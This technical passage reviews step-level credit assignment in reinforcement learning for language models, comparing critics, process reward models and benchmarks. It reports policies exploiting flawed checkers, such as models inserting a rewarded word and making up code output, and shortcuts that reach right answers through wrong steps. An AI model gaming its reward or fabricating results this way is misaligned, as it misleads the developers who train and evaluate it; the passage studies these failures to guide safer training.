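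Suppose the critic estimates the chance of success after the remark about cycling at 0.45, when the true chance is still 0.40. At $\lambda = 0$ the remark receives +0.05. The next $\delta$ starts from the inflated 0.45, so it is 0.05 too low. A larger $\lambda$ passes more of that correction back to the remark, leaving a bias of $(1-\lambda) \times 0.05$. At $\lambda = 0.9$ the bias is 0.005, and the crossover moves from 6 updates to 625.

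That calculation assumes that the critic recovers after one step. But the remark stays in the text, and the critic may go on overrating everything that follows it. In that case, only the true reward at the end, $n$ steps later, corrects the error, and the bias is $(1-\lambda^n) \times 0.05$. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and 20 steps to go, the bias is about 0.044, so using $\lambda$ has removed little of it. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) derives a bias that shrinks as the estimate uses more real steps, but this result depends on discounting and on the critic's errors at different steps not being systematically correlated. A lasting preference for some phrase would violate the second condition.

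For a single idle behaviour, a critic that has bias $\varepsilon$ but adds no noise accumulates less error than noisy, unbiased outcome credit until update $K$, the same crossover as before. A critic with a bias of 0.01 would do less harm than outcome credit's random errors in a run of 100 updates, but more in a run of 1,000.

The stronger argument for a critic concerns useful steps in long rollouts. Yang and colleagues warn that in rollouts with hundreds of steps, noise from uniform credit can overwhelm the learning signal, and the formula for $K$ may explain why. If a total gain of 0.75 is spread over 300 steps, the average step raises the chance of success by 0.0025. With the settings above, a useful step of that size would need about 2,500 updates to stand out from the noise. A critic that halved the noise would cut this to about 625. But its bias would need to stay well below 0.0025,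 or the policy would learn overrated idle steps faster than typical useful ones. Longer rollouts therefore increase both the benefit of a critic and the accuracy it needs.

Fresh continuations can provide step credit without relying on a critic's scores, though bias can still enter. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a model judge only picks a promising segment of a successful rollout. Resampling from just before and just after the segment then gives an unbiased estimate of what it contributed. However, the method adds this estimate to the advantage only when it is positive. Suppose the segment has no effect, the policy succeeds half the time, and there are eight continuations from each point. Because negative estimates are dropped, chance differences then give the segment an average bonus of about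 0.10 before scaling. The bonus goes to whatever kind of segment the judge tends to pick. The method still beat GRPO by 9.9% and 7.1% in relative terms with two small models, averaged over three agent tasks, so any such bias did not outweigh the benefit in those runs.

### Why training finds the steps a critic overrates

So far $\varepsilon$ has been a fixed error on a behaviour chosen in advance. In practice a critic overrates some steps and underrates others, and training does not sample them evenly, because it shifts probability towards whatever scores well. The replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which Rad and colleagues use to describe GRPO, gives a simple model of this. The share of each kind of step grows in proportion to its score minus the average score. If a score is the step's true value $u$ plus the critic's error $e$, the average error among the steps the policy takes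 changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[e] = \operatorname{Cov}(u+e,\,e) = \operatorname{Var}(e) + \operatorname{Cov}(u,e).$$

When the errors are unrelated to the true values, the last term is zero and the average error rises as long as the errors vary, even if the critic's errors average zero before training. For example, if a critic scores 1,000 equally useful wordings of a step with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring wording, which training favours, will be overrated by about 0.32 on average.

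Underrating good steps is less dangerous than overrating bad ones, because the policy can move to other steps that the critic rates correctly. Egashira and colleagues tested this on long decimal sums, using a perfect checker to which they added errors. In one run, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Almost all correct answers failed at first, but a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy then improved. This only works when the policy has an alternative, so if a checker rejects everything in some subject, the policy can learn nothing there.

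Planted errors that accepted wrong answers did more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. As well as inserting "python", the models wrote code and then made up its output, so rewarding one word also encouraged a whole way of answering.

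Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. They found that they could largely predict the result from how often the phrase appeared before training and from its conditional advantage, meaning the average true advantage of the responses that contained it. Common phrases led to collapse when they were associated with wrong answers and to a plateau when they were associated with right ones. Rare phrases mostly died out when associated with wrong answers but could still spread when associated with right ones.

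The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained models did. In another test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the truth on either side, and training reached a plateau. When the team changed the checker to accept near misses on one side only, it made fewer errors but the trained models did worse, apparently because the reward steadily pushed them towards answers on that side.

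Jia and colleagues' theory explains how a critic that is accurate on average can still do damage. When a policy trains on estimated advantages, the true reward it loses is at most $2H\sqrt{C}$ times the critic's root-mean-square error, plus any loss from imperfect optimisation. $C$ is now the largest factor by which any policy could take a step more often than it appears in the data used to measure the error. Suppose a critic is exact except on one kind of step, which makes up one in 10,000 test steps. If it overrates that step by 1, the full reward for a right answer, its root-mean-square error is only 0.01. But a trained policy could take that step in every rollout, so $C$ is about 10,000, and $\sqrt{C}$ times the error is about 1.

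The usual training data may also bias critics towards overrating steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that wrong solutions contain many correct steps, so labels for single steps are positive much more often than labels for whole solutions. Process reward models (PRMs) trained on step labels tend to accept wrong steps, and one overrated step can raise the score of an entire response.

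No existing theory predicts how far a particular critic's errors will spread. Gupta and Joshi describe this as the largest gap in the field, because existing analysis covers random errors but not errors that a policy can learn to trigger under GRPO-style training. The formula for $K$ does give a rough idea of how accurate a critic must be. Over 1,000 updates of 64 rollouts, a bias above about 0.004 on a common behaviour would outweigh the noise. A developer would need more than 100,000 continuations with the behaviour, and as many without it, to detect a difference that small at two standard errors when success rates are near one half.

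## Choosing where the step scores come from

No critic has a bias known to be below 0.004, so a developer has to choose which kind of error to accept. Some critics estimate a step's contribution (how much it changed the chance of a right answer), while others judge its soundness. A few recent designs use a model's judgement for only part of the scoring and check the rest with rollouts, fixed rules or a second model.

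### Fresh rollouts from every step

The most direct way to estimate contribution is to run the resampling test from the cycling example on every step of every training rollout, as Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues did in *VinePPO* (2024). Returning to an earlier point is easy with text, because the policy only has to read the solution so far and carry on. From each point $s_t$ it writes $K$ completions, which earn rewards $R_1,\dots,R_K$ of 0 or 1. The step's advantage is the change in the average:

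$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

Every token in the step receives this advantage. The completions serve only to estimate it, and the policy does not train on them. The estimate is unbiased even with a single completion per point.

It is also noisy. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average of $K$ completions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, which is about 0.18 for eight completions at 50%. A step's advantage is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error is larger:

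$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{K}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 + 0.25}{8}} = 0.25.$$

In the cycling example, step 1 raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.40. With eight completions from each point, the estimated gain would be negative about 18% of the time and exactly zero another 17%, so a useful step would often go unrewarded. The idle remark would typically score about 0.24 above or below zero, although these errors average out over many rollouts. Neighbouring steps also share an estimate, so a lucky batch of completions after step 2 raises step 2's score and lowers step 3's by the same amount.

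Adding completions reduces the noise slowly. At 50% success, detecting a change of 0.05 at two standard errors takes 800 completions from each point. The noise is smaller where the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails. With eight completions, the standard error is 0.08 at 95% success, compared with 0.18 at 50%.

VinePPO still beat both GRPO and PPO, the older method that GRPO simplified, on school and competition maths with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. All the methods trained on the same number of rollouts. VinePPO's updates generally took longer because of the extra completions, but it reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps had little or no advantage, which fits the earlier evidence that idle steps are common.

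The number of completions needed grows with the number of steps. A five-step solution has four points between steps, so sampling eight completions from each point takes 32 in total. At the same rate, a 64-turn agent run would need about 500 partial runs, each starting from a restored copy of the environment.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses completions to label training data for a process reward model (PRM). A model generates completions from every step in a large set of solutions. In the simplest version, a step counts as good if any completion from it reaches the right answer. Once trained, the PRM scores new steps without further completions.

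These labels show whether the model could still succeed from that point, not whether the step was correct. If each completion after a step has a 5% chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed 34% of the time, and the step will then count as good. A wrong step that the model usually repairs also counts as good. The labels depend on the model that wrote the completions, so they become outdated as the policy improves. A PRM can also learn the errors in its labels and repeat them in every update, whereas fresh completions produce new random errors each time.

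*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a maths solution. A Math-Shepherd PRM scored 31.5 out of 100, and a PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5. The two PRMs started from different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

### Learned predictions of success

PPO gets its step credit from a value network, trained alongside the policy to predict the final reward from the text so far. One pass over a rollout gives a value at every token, with no extra completions. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared these predictions with the true chances of success and found them biased. When the networks ranked alternative next steps, they barely beat random choice. This is probably because a network can reduce its training error a good deal by recognising which problems are easy, without learning which steps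 help. Careless tuning is a less likely explanation, since the team had searched extensively for good PPO settings. If value networks are this poor at comparing steps, GRPO's success without one is less surprising.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) scores each step written by the policy in training by how much it changes a second policy's chance of finishing correctly. The paper calls this second policy the prover. If the prover is very strong or very weak, the scores don't distinguish between steps, because it succeeds or fails from almost any point. One of the suggested provers takes the best of several attempts by a base model.

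The choice of prover changes how the credit is divided. Suppose the prover makes four attempts and succeeds if any of them is right, so a chance of $p$ becomes $1-(1-p)^4$. In the cycling example, step 1 now raises the chance of success from 0.68 to 0.87, a gain of 0.19, and the cancelled sixes in step 3 raise it from 0.87 to almost 1, a gain of 0.13. Step 1 now earns more than step 3, although it earned much less under the policy's own chances (0.15 against 0.55). The shortcut still earns positive credit. Jia and colleagues' result implies that exact scores from a fixed prover leave the ranking of policies unchanged. In practice, however, Setlur and colleagues train a network to predict the prover's progress, and its errors enter the reward. They report that training with these scores was five to six times as sample-efficient as training with a learned outcome reward, and over 6% more accurate.

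Implicit PRMs need neither step labels nor extra completions, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) treats them as a separate class. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model, a frozen reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a trainable copy $\pi_\phi$. They define the score of a whole response $y$ as

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

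and train $\pi_\phi$ so that the score is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term per token:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Each term is then the reward for its token. In theory, the running total up to a token is a kind of average of the final score over all the ways the reference model could finish, with better endings given more weight. An implicit PRM is therefore a critic of contribution, measured under the reference model.

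*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) used these rewards in a training method called PRIME. PRIME updates $\pi_\phi$ on each new batch of rollouts using only their outcome labels (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024), so the critic can follow the policy as it changes. The extra compute goes mainly to running two models and training one of them. PRIME raised average scores by 15.1% over the supervised model it started from, though that gain includes whatever outcome training alone would have added.

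The weakness of implicit rewards is that the labels apply only to the total. If the remark about cycling happens to be more common in successful rollouts, the trainable copy may learn to assign it a higher probability there, and the remark will then earn a reward. With $\beta = 0.05$, a sentence twice as likely under $\pi_\phi$ as under the reference earns $0.05 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.035$. The incidental reinforcement now happens inside the critic. Regular updates should limit it, because a remark that spreads to failed rollouts no longer predicts success. Yuan and colleagues found that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement, perhaps because the implicit PRM had already learned what those labels contain or because the labels were too poor to help.

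A language model can also judge each step's contribution by reading the run. In CriticSearch, the search-agent method from Zhang and colleagues, a frozen model is given the question, the finished run and the correct answer, and marks each search as good or bad. Under its instructions, a search is bad if it is redundant, repeated, misdirected or badly worded. The good searches in a run share one unit of credit equally, and the bad ones receive none. In the comparison with 12 human raters, a seven-billion-parameter critic matched the human ratings about as well as ten rollouts from each action, and a 30-billion-parameter critic did better. But the test may favour critics over rollouts, because the raters also judged the searches by reading them.

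CriticSearch adds little to training time. With a three-billion-parameter policy and a critic of the same size, each update took 79.5 seconds instead of 68.4. With a seven-billion-parameter pair, the time fell from 114.7 to 110.9 seconds, apparently because the policy learned to make fewer redundant searches. Much of the benefit depended on showing the critic the correct answer. The larger policy averaged 35.3% with outcome rewards alone, 36.6% with a critic that did not see the answer and 38.4% with one that did.

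### Judgements of soundness

The best-known data for training critics to judge soundness is PRM800K, human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected on only about 12,000 problems. Human labelling is expensive, but a PRM trained on the labels takes little compute to run. Its errors are likely to be worst on steps unlike those the annotators saw. The annotators labelled each solution only up to its first wrong step, so the PRM learned little about the steps that follow an error, but it has to score those steps too when it is used to train a policy. The solutions also came from a model of the GPT-4 generation, and newer policies write differently.

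*CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses an off-the-shelf model of 70 or 72 billion parameters instead of training a critic. The model reads a numbered solution and lists the wrong steps in one pass. The model is prompted not to mark a step wrong merely for using an earlier wrong result, as in the step count described earlier. The training code then subtracts a fixed penalty from every token in the flagged steps.

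Because one critique can be wrong by chance, CAPO's judge normally writes four. One version flags a step only if all four critiques do, and another flags it if at least half do. Suppose each critique catches 70% of wrong steps and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, independently of the others. Requiring all four to agree would almost eliminate false alarms but catch only 24% of wrong steps. Requiring at least half would catch 92% but wrongly flag 5% of sound steps. But critiques from one model are not independent, so if the judge always accepts a confident jump to the right expression, more critiques will not catch it.

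In CAPO's experiments, the extra critiques helped some policies much more than others. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen policy averaged 34.4% on maths tests with one critique and 34.8% with four under the half-or-more rule. GRPO averaged 31.2%, but it was a weak baseline here because it had not improved on the supervised model (31.3%). A three-billion-parameter Llama policy averaged 20.6% with one critique, below GRPO's 21.6%, but reached 23.7% with four under the same rule. The judge uses a lot of compute, however, because with 16 rollouts per problem, four critiques of each require 64 readings by a model ten times the size of the policy.

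A rubric makes the judge's task more specific. Mang and colleagues score each solution against a list of requirements for that problem, and *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* applies the idea to single steps. A rubric for the cycling problem might require the solution to reduce 16/64 by a valid method and then apply the share to 40 pupils. The cancelled sixes would fail the first requirement, and the remark about cycling would satisfy neither. The main risk is that the rubric omits a valid method. For example, a pupil could divide 64 by 16 to get 4, then divide 40 by 4, without reducing a fraction. A person or a model also has to write a rubric for every problem.

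Rahman and colleagues use repeated judgements to produce training labels for a smaller critic. They sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems and had a 32-billion-parameter model verify every solution 16 times, about a million verifications in all. Each step's label is the majority verdict. They also kept one of the 16 written verifications whose verdicts match the majority on every step, so that a critic can also learn from its explanations.

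The resulting 14-billion-parameter critic scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for a critic trained on single verifications. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. The team also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the synthetic labels. Their labels agreed with the majority verdicts on 89% of the steps and with single verifications on 76%. Voting also helped when the verifier was no larger than the critic, raising the score from 61.8 to 65.1 with a 14-billion-parameter verifier.

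Voting removes only the errors that the verifier makes less than half the time. If it misjudges one kind of step 30% of the time, the majority of 16 independent verdicts will be wrong about 3% of the time. If it misjudges another kind 70% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 93% of the time. Labels made by voting are therefore more accurate overall, but their remaining errors are more consistent, and a policy can learn to exploit consistent errors.

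### Showing the judge the correct answer

CAPO gives its judge the correct final answer, on the theory that this makes errors easier to find. But Rahman and colleagues report that a critic trained on labels from a verifier that saw the correct answer scored 66.4, below the 67.5 for one trained on labels from voting without the answer. They explain that the answer anchors the verifier on the outcome, so it accepts flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and rejects sound steps when it is wrong.

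This bias would matter a great deal for working shortcuts. A verifier given the answer 10 may accept the cancelled sixes because they lead to it. However, the evidence for this bias is indirect. The same figures show that the correct answer helped on balance, since a single verification without it gave only 63.9. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of voting from the effect of hiding the answer. The 788 hand-labelled steps don't show the answer's effect either, because the team used them to compare voting with single verification.

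Xie and colleagues tested CAPO with and without showing the judge the answer. Showing it raised the trained policy's average on maths tests from 32.4% to 33.1%. But these tests count right answers, so a policy can do well on them even if its judge accepted shortcuts that work. A developer who wants to discourage shortcuts should take solutions that reach the right answer, run the judge on them with and without the answer, and have people examine the steps where the verdicts differ.

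### Critics with a check on part of their work

PROVER, a method from Jung and colleagues, is related to VinePPO but takes less compute. It works on groups in which one to three of eight rollouts succeeded. A judge compares the shortest successful run with the failed ones, looks for a difficulty that several failures share, and picks a segment of at most four turns that overcomes it. The method then sets the segment's credit by running eight fresh continuations from its start and eight from its end.

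This required little extra generation. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, PROVER generated 243,000 tokens per update, against 237,000 for GRPO and 421,000 for a method that measured fixed thirds of every successful run in the same groups. With a two-billion-parameter policy, PROVER averaged 59.4% over three agent tasks, against 54.1% for GRPO and 53.6% for GRPO with the same rollout budget as PROVER, so extra rollouts alone do not explain the gain.

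The judge matters more than the division of labour suggests. With segments chosen at random but the same check, a four-billion-parameter policy averaged 59.7%, compared with 60.1% for GRPO and 64.4% for PROVER. The continuations alone therefore did not produce the gain, and the judge's preferences influence which behaviour gets extra credit. At a 50% success rate, about 40% of segments with no effect would also pass the check by luck, which causes the unearned bonus described earlier.

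*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) adds fixed rules to a model's judgement. Its agents fix software and work at a command line. The agent first writes a plan for each task, and a language model translates the plan into stages with formal conditions in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A stage earns +1 if its closing conditions hold and −1 otherwise. Code checks some of the conditions, but a language model judges those that need interpretation.

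To stop the policy from satisfying that judge with empty rituals, the team added six rules that Lean and Python code apply to every step. The rules penalise:

- running the same command a third time in a row;
- commands that do nothing or only wait;
- commands that only print fixed text;
- scripts that only print fixed values;
- steps before the last one that contain no action;
- repeating a command within a stage in which nothing has changed the environment.

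A step receives a penalty for breaking a rule but no bonus for following the rules, so the policy can't collect reward from the rules themselves. In a 30-update test, a nine-billion-parameter model solved 56.0% of a set of software problems with the rules and 49.4% without them.

The rules give the same result every time, but they identify idle steps only by their form. They miss pointless commands that fit none of the patterns, and they might penalise a useful pause for a server to start. The formal guarantee is also limited, because language models still translate the plan, assign steps to stages and judge the open-ended conditions, and Lean checks only what follows from their output. Another language model checked 1,200 runs and found errors in 8.0% of the translated conditions, 6.2% of the assignments and 4.8% of the stage rewards. The team reviewed 180 of that model's verdicts and disagreed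 with one.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) uses a second verifier to check the first. The first reads a whole proof, lists its flaws and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If its training rewarded only the score, it could reject a bad proof while listing flaws that don't exist. The second verifier therefore checks whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score, and its verdict becomes part of the first verifier's reward. The second verifier's ratings of the first's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the first's scores. These ratings aren't independent evidence that the analyses improved, because the first verifier was trained to satisfy the second.

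This check is better at catching false reports of flaws than missed flaws, because the second verifier starts from the flaws the first one reported. Missed flaws are more dangerous when training a policy, since they lead the critic to overrate bad steps. DeepSeek's method also scores whole proofs, so a developer would have to match each confirmed flaw to a specific step before using it to assign credit.

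### Which critics suit idle steps and which suit shortcuts

Critics that score each step's contribution to success can remove credit from idle steps if their scores replace the uniform outcome credit rather than add to it. They cannot discourage shortcuts that work, because those shortcuts raise the chance of success. PROVER does not remove credit from idle steps, because it only adds a bonus to the chosen segment and leaves the rest of the rollout with its usual GRPO credit.

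A critic that checks soundness can mark down shortcuts that work, as long as it detects them. It also catches idle steps that are wrong, but usually not those that are correct but useless, like the remark about cycling. To address both problems, a developer can ask the judge to mark redundant steps as well as wrong ones, or use a rubric that credits only the steps the solution needs. Fixed rules can help with idle steps that have a recognisable form, and with shortcuts such as hard-coded test outputs if someone can write a reliable rule for them.

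| Source of scores | What it estimates | Main error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh rollouts during training | Change in the policy's chance of success | Random noise, about 0.25 per step with eight completions | Several completions per step in every update |
| PRM trained on rollout labels | Whether an earlier model could still succeed | Accepts repairable mistakes; labels become outdated | Many completions once, then cheap |
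| Value network | The policy's chance of success | Bias; ranks steps poorly | A second network to train |
| Progress under a prover | Change in another policy's chance of success | Poor choice of prover; prediction errors | Prover completions for training, then cheap |
| Implicit rewards | Change in expected outcome score under a reference model | Rewards text that merely accompanies success | Two extra models, one of them in training |
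| Judge of finished runs | Usefulness of each action | The judge's preferences | One reading per run |
| PRM trained on human labels | Correctness of each step | Unfamiliar steps and steps after an error | Expensive labels, then cheap |
| Off-the-shelf judge | Correctness of each step | Blind spots that repeated critiques share | Several readings per rollout by a large model |
| Problem-specific rubric | Whether the work meets listed requirements | Valid methods missing from the rubric | A rubric per problem and a judge |
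| PRM trained on majority verdicts | A verifier's usual verdict on each step | Mistakes the verifier makes consistently | 16 readings per training solution, then cheap |
| Judge picks a segment, rollouts score it | Change in success across the segment | Lucky estimates and the judge's choice of segments | 16 continuations and a judge per eligible group |
| Fixed rules | Whether a step matches a listed pattern | Bad steps outside the patterns | Effort to write, then almost free |
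| Second verifier | Whether the first verifier's complaints are real | Flaws that the first verifier overlooked | A second reading of each analysis |

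## Testing a critic before training on it

A developer can look for many of these errors before using the critic in training. The easiest test is to compare the critic's verdicts with mistakes that people have already marked. A more demanding test is to edit solutions and check whether the critic's score changes when it should. The most demanding is to have an optimiser search for text that the critic overrates.

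### Finding errors that people have marked

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote for school, competition and olympiad problems. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution as sound. They ignored later steps because it is debatable whether a valid deduction from a wrong number counts as correct. The team kept a solution only if three experts agreed on it, and dropped about 30% of the candidate solutions, nearly all because no three out of five experts agreed. The disputed solutions were probably the hardest to judge, so scores on the rest may overstate a critic's accuracy. A critic gets a case right if it names the same first wrong step as the experts or accepts a solution they marked as sound. As before, the score is the harmonic mean of the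 accuracies on flawed and sound solutions.

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses planted errors instead. The team took correct solutions from Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert eight kinds of fault, such as a contradiction, a missing condition, a confident false statement or a redundant step. A ninth category contains only correct alternative solutions. Every step in the 6,216 cases is labelled, so the benchmark also tests what a critic does after the first error. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and accepted more than 92% of the changes. However, planted errors may not resemble a policy's own. A critic trained on PRM800K has also already been trained on the source solutions, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves such critics out of its PRMBench comparison.

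| Critic | ProcessBench | First error found in flawed right-answer solutions | PRMBench | PRMBench, redundant steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 31.5 | 14% | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 42.1 | 17% | 65.1 | 56.4 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 73.5 | 56% | 65.5 | 49.0 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 78.3 | 66% | 68.2 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 61.9 | – | 66.8 | 57.0 |
| o1-mini as judge | 87.9 | – | 68.8 | 65.6 |
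| Humans | – | – | 83.8 | 80.2 |

The general models in the table date from 2024, though *GPRM* (2026) still uses the same ProcessBench figures for o1-mini and GPT-4o as baselines. Newer models probably score higher, so a developer should run the tests on the judge that will do the scoring. The two benchmarks also rank critics differently. Skywork's PRM almost matches the smaller Qwen PRM on PRMBench but scores 31 points lower on ProcessBench.

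The percentages in the middle column matter most for working shortcuts. They cover the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Outcome training reinforces these solutions, and a critic of soundness should mark them down. The counts come from Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen team discussed earlier. Their published averages give the 7 school-maths cases as much weight as the 259 from the hardest problem set, so the table pools all 521 cases instead, which lowers Skywork's figure from 28% to 17%. Even the best process reward model in the table misses the first error in a third of these solutions.

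### Which way a critic errs

A single benchmark score doesn't show whether a critic more often approves wrong steps or rejects correct ones. A critic that judges 60% of flawed solutions and 90% of sound ones correctly scores 72 on ProcessBench, and so does a critic with the two figures reversed. The first is worse for training, because a policy can learn to produce the wrong steps that the critic approves. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* therefore reports the two error rates separately, and its method slightly increases wrongful rejections but reduces wrongful approvals by more.

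Many critics are biased towards accepting steps, including wrong ones. Song and colleagues found that the PRM ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of wrong ones. For an 8-billion-parameter PRM from the RLHFlow project, the figures were 95.0% and 13.0%. GPT-4o had a milder form of this bias, at 82.9% and 58.2%. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise reports that critics generally find it harder to detect errors than to recognise correct solutions.

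In the count of Qwen3-8B's steps, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong. If ReasonEval-7B had the same error rates on those steps, 15.5% of the steps it approved would still be wrong, so its approval would carry almost no information. With GPT-4o's error rates, about 10% of the approved steps would be wrong.

The lean also depends on the cut-off the developer sets between good and bad scores. In Song and colleagues' comparison, Skywork's PRM leaned towards rejection, accepting only 30.1% of correct steps. But its overall PRMBench score in that comparison was 36.2, against 65.1 in their main results, so the two evaluations probably used different cut-offs. Zheng and colleagues chose Skywork's cut-off using school problems. When they used olympiad problems instead, its accuracy on sound olympiad solutions rose from 32% to 48%. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test that extends to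 scientific reasoning, sets a separate cut-off for each subject. Training code often uses the raw score with no cut-off, so a developer should also check how much the raw scores of correct and wrong steps differ.

PRMBench's redundant steps are the closest match to idle steps in either benchmark. The larger Qwen PRM averaged 73.9 on the categories that test soundness but scored 50.4 on redundancy, and random guessing scores 50 on PRMBench overall. This fits the earlier point that a critic that judges soundness usually passes steps that are correct but useless, like the remark about cycling.

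Neither benchmark suits a critic that predicts success. Such a critic should give the cancelled sixes a high score, which ProcessBench would count as a mistake. A better test is to compare the critic's scores with success rates from fresh completions. Kazemnejad and colleagues did this and found that value networks ranked steps poorly.

### Why picking the best of several solutions flatters a PRM

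Before these benchmarks existed, developers mostly tested PRMs as Lightman and colleagues did, by best-of-N selection. The PRM picks one of N solutions, and its score is how often the chosen solution has the right final answer. Zhang and colleagues relied on this test while developing their own PRMs and concluded that it had misled them.

They fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter model on several kinds of step labels. They made their own rollout labels using Math-Shepherd's simplest rule, with eight completions per step.

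| Source of step labels | Solutions used | Best of 8, % right | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter judge, same 860,000 solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on human labels scored well above the others despite having the least data. Every PRM here started from the same model, so the base model can't explain the gap between Math-Shepherd's labels and human ones, as it might for the similar gap in the figures from *ScalePRM*. On best-of-eight, the PRM trained on the team's rollout labels came first and the one trained on human labels came third. But the differences are small enough to be noise, and none of the four PRMs beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%).

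Rollout labels worked worse than the judge's labels on hard problems. On the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the team's own rollouts found the first error in only 12.1% of flawed solutions and accepted only 54.4% of sound ones. The PRM trained on the judge's labels scored 22.3% and 95.4%. This is probably because all eight completions from a correct step in a very hard problem often fail, and the rollout method then labels the step as wrong.

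Best-of-N overrates PRMs that tolerate wrong steps because it counts only final answers. In ProcessBench, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to school problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. A best-of-N test doesn't penalize a PRM for scoring these solutions highly, but a PRM that marks them down may select a wrong answer instead and score worse. Developers who tune a PRM on best-of-N are therefore selecting partly for tolerance of unsound reasoning. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this in four public PRMs. In more than 40% of solutions, those PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the final answer. Because the lowest score often determines a solution's rank, these PRMs were largely judging outcomes.

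Song and colleagues also found almost no relationship between PRMBench scores and best-of-eight results across seven PRMs, with a rank correlation of −0.05. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored lowest of the seven on PRMBench but was better at picking answers than Qwen's, which scored highest. Best-of-eight results also varied little among the seven, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points compared with 6.4 on PRMBench.

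To address this, Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The Qwen PRMs in the earlier table came from a larger version of this procedure. Filtering by agreement removes errors that only one of the two methods makes. Both might still accept a remembered answer, because completions from it succeed and a judge may not notice the missing derivation.

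### Edits that should change the score and edits that should not

Marked errors show how often a critic is wrong but not what it responds to. A developer can test that with controlled edits to the question or the solution. Rewording the step "a quarter of 40 is 10" shouldn't change its score. Changing the question so that the second school has 60 pupils, while leaving the solution alone, should lower it.

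In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) made thousands of such edits to ProcessBench solutions and recorded how much the score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested the seven-billion-parameter PRMs from Qwen and Skywork. GPT-4o wrote and checked the edits, and people reviewed those that changed the score by more than 0.5.

| Edit | Qwen PRM, mean change | Skywork PRM, mean change |
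|---|---|---|
| *Meaning unchanged* | | |
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the wording within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| *Solution no longer valid or no longer checkable* | | |
| Attach an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
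| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

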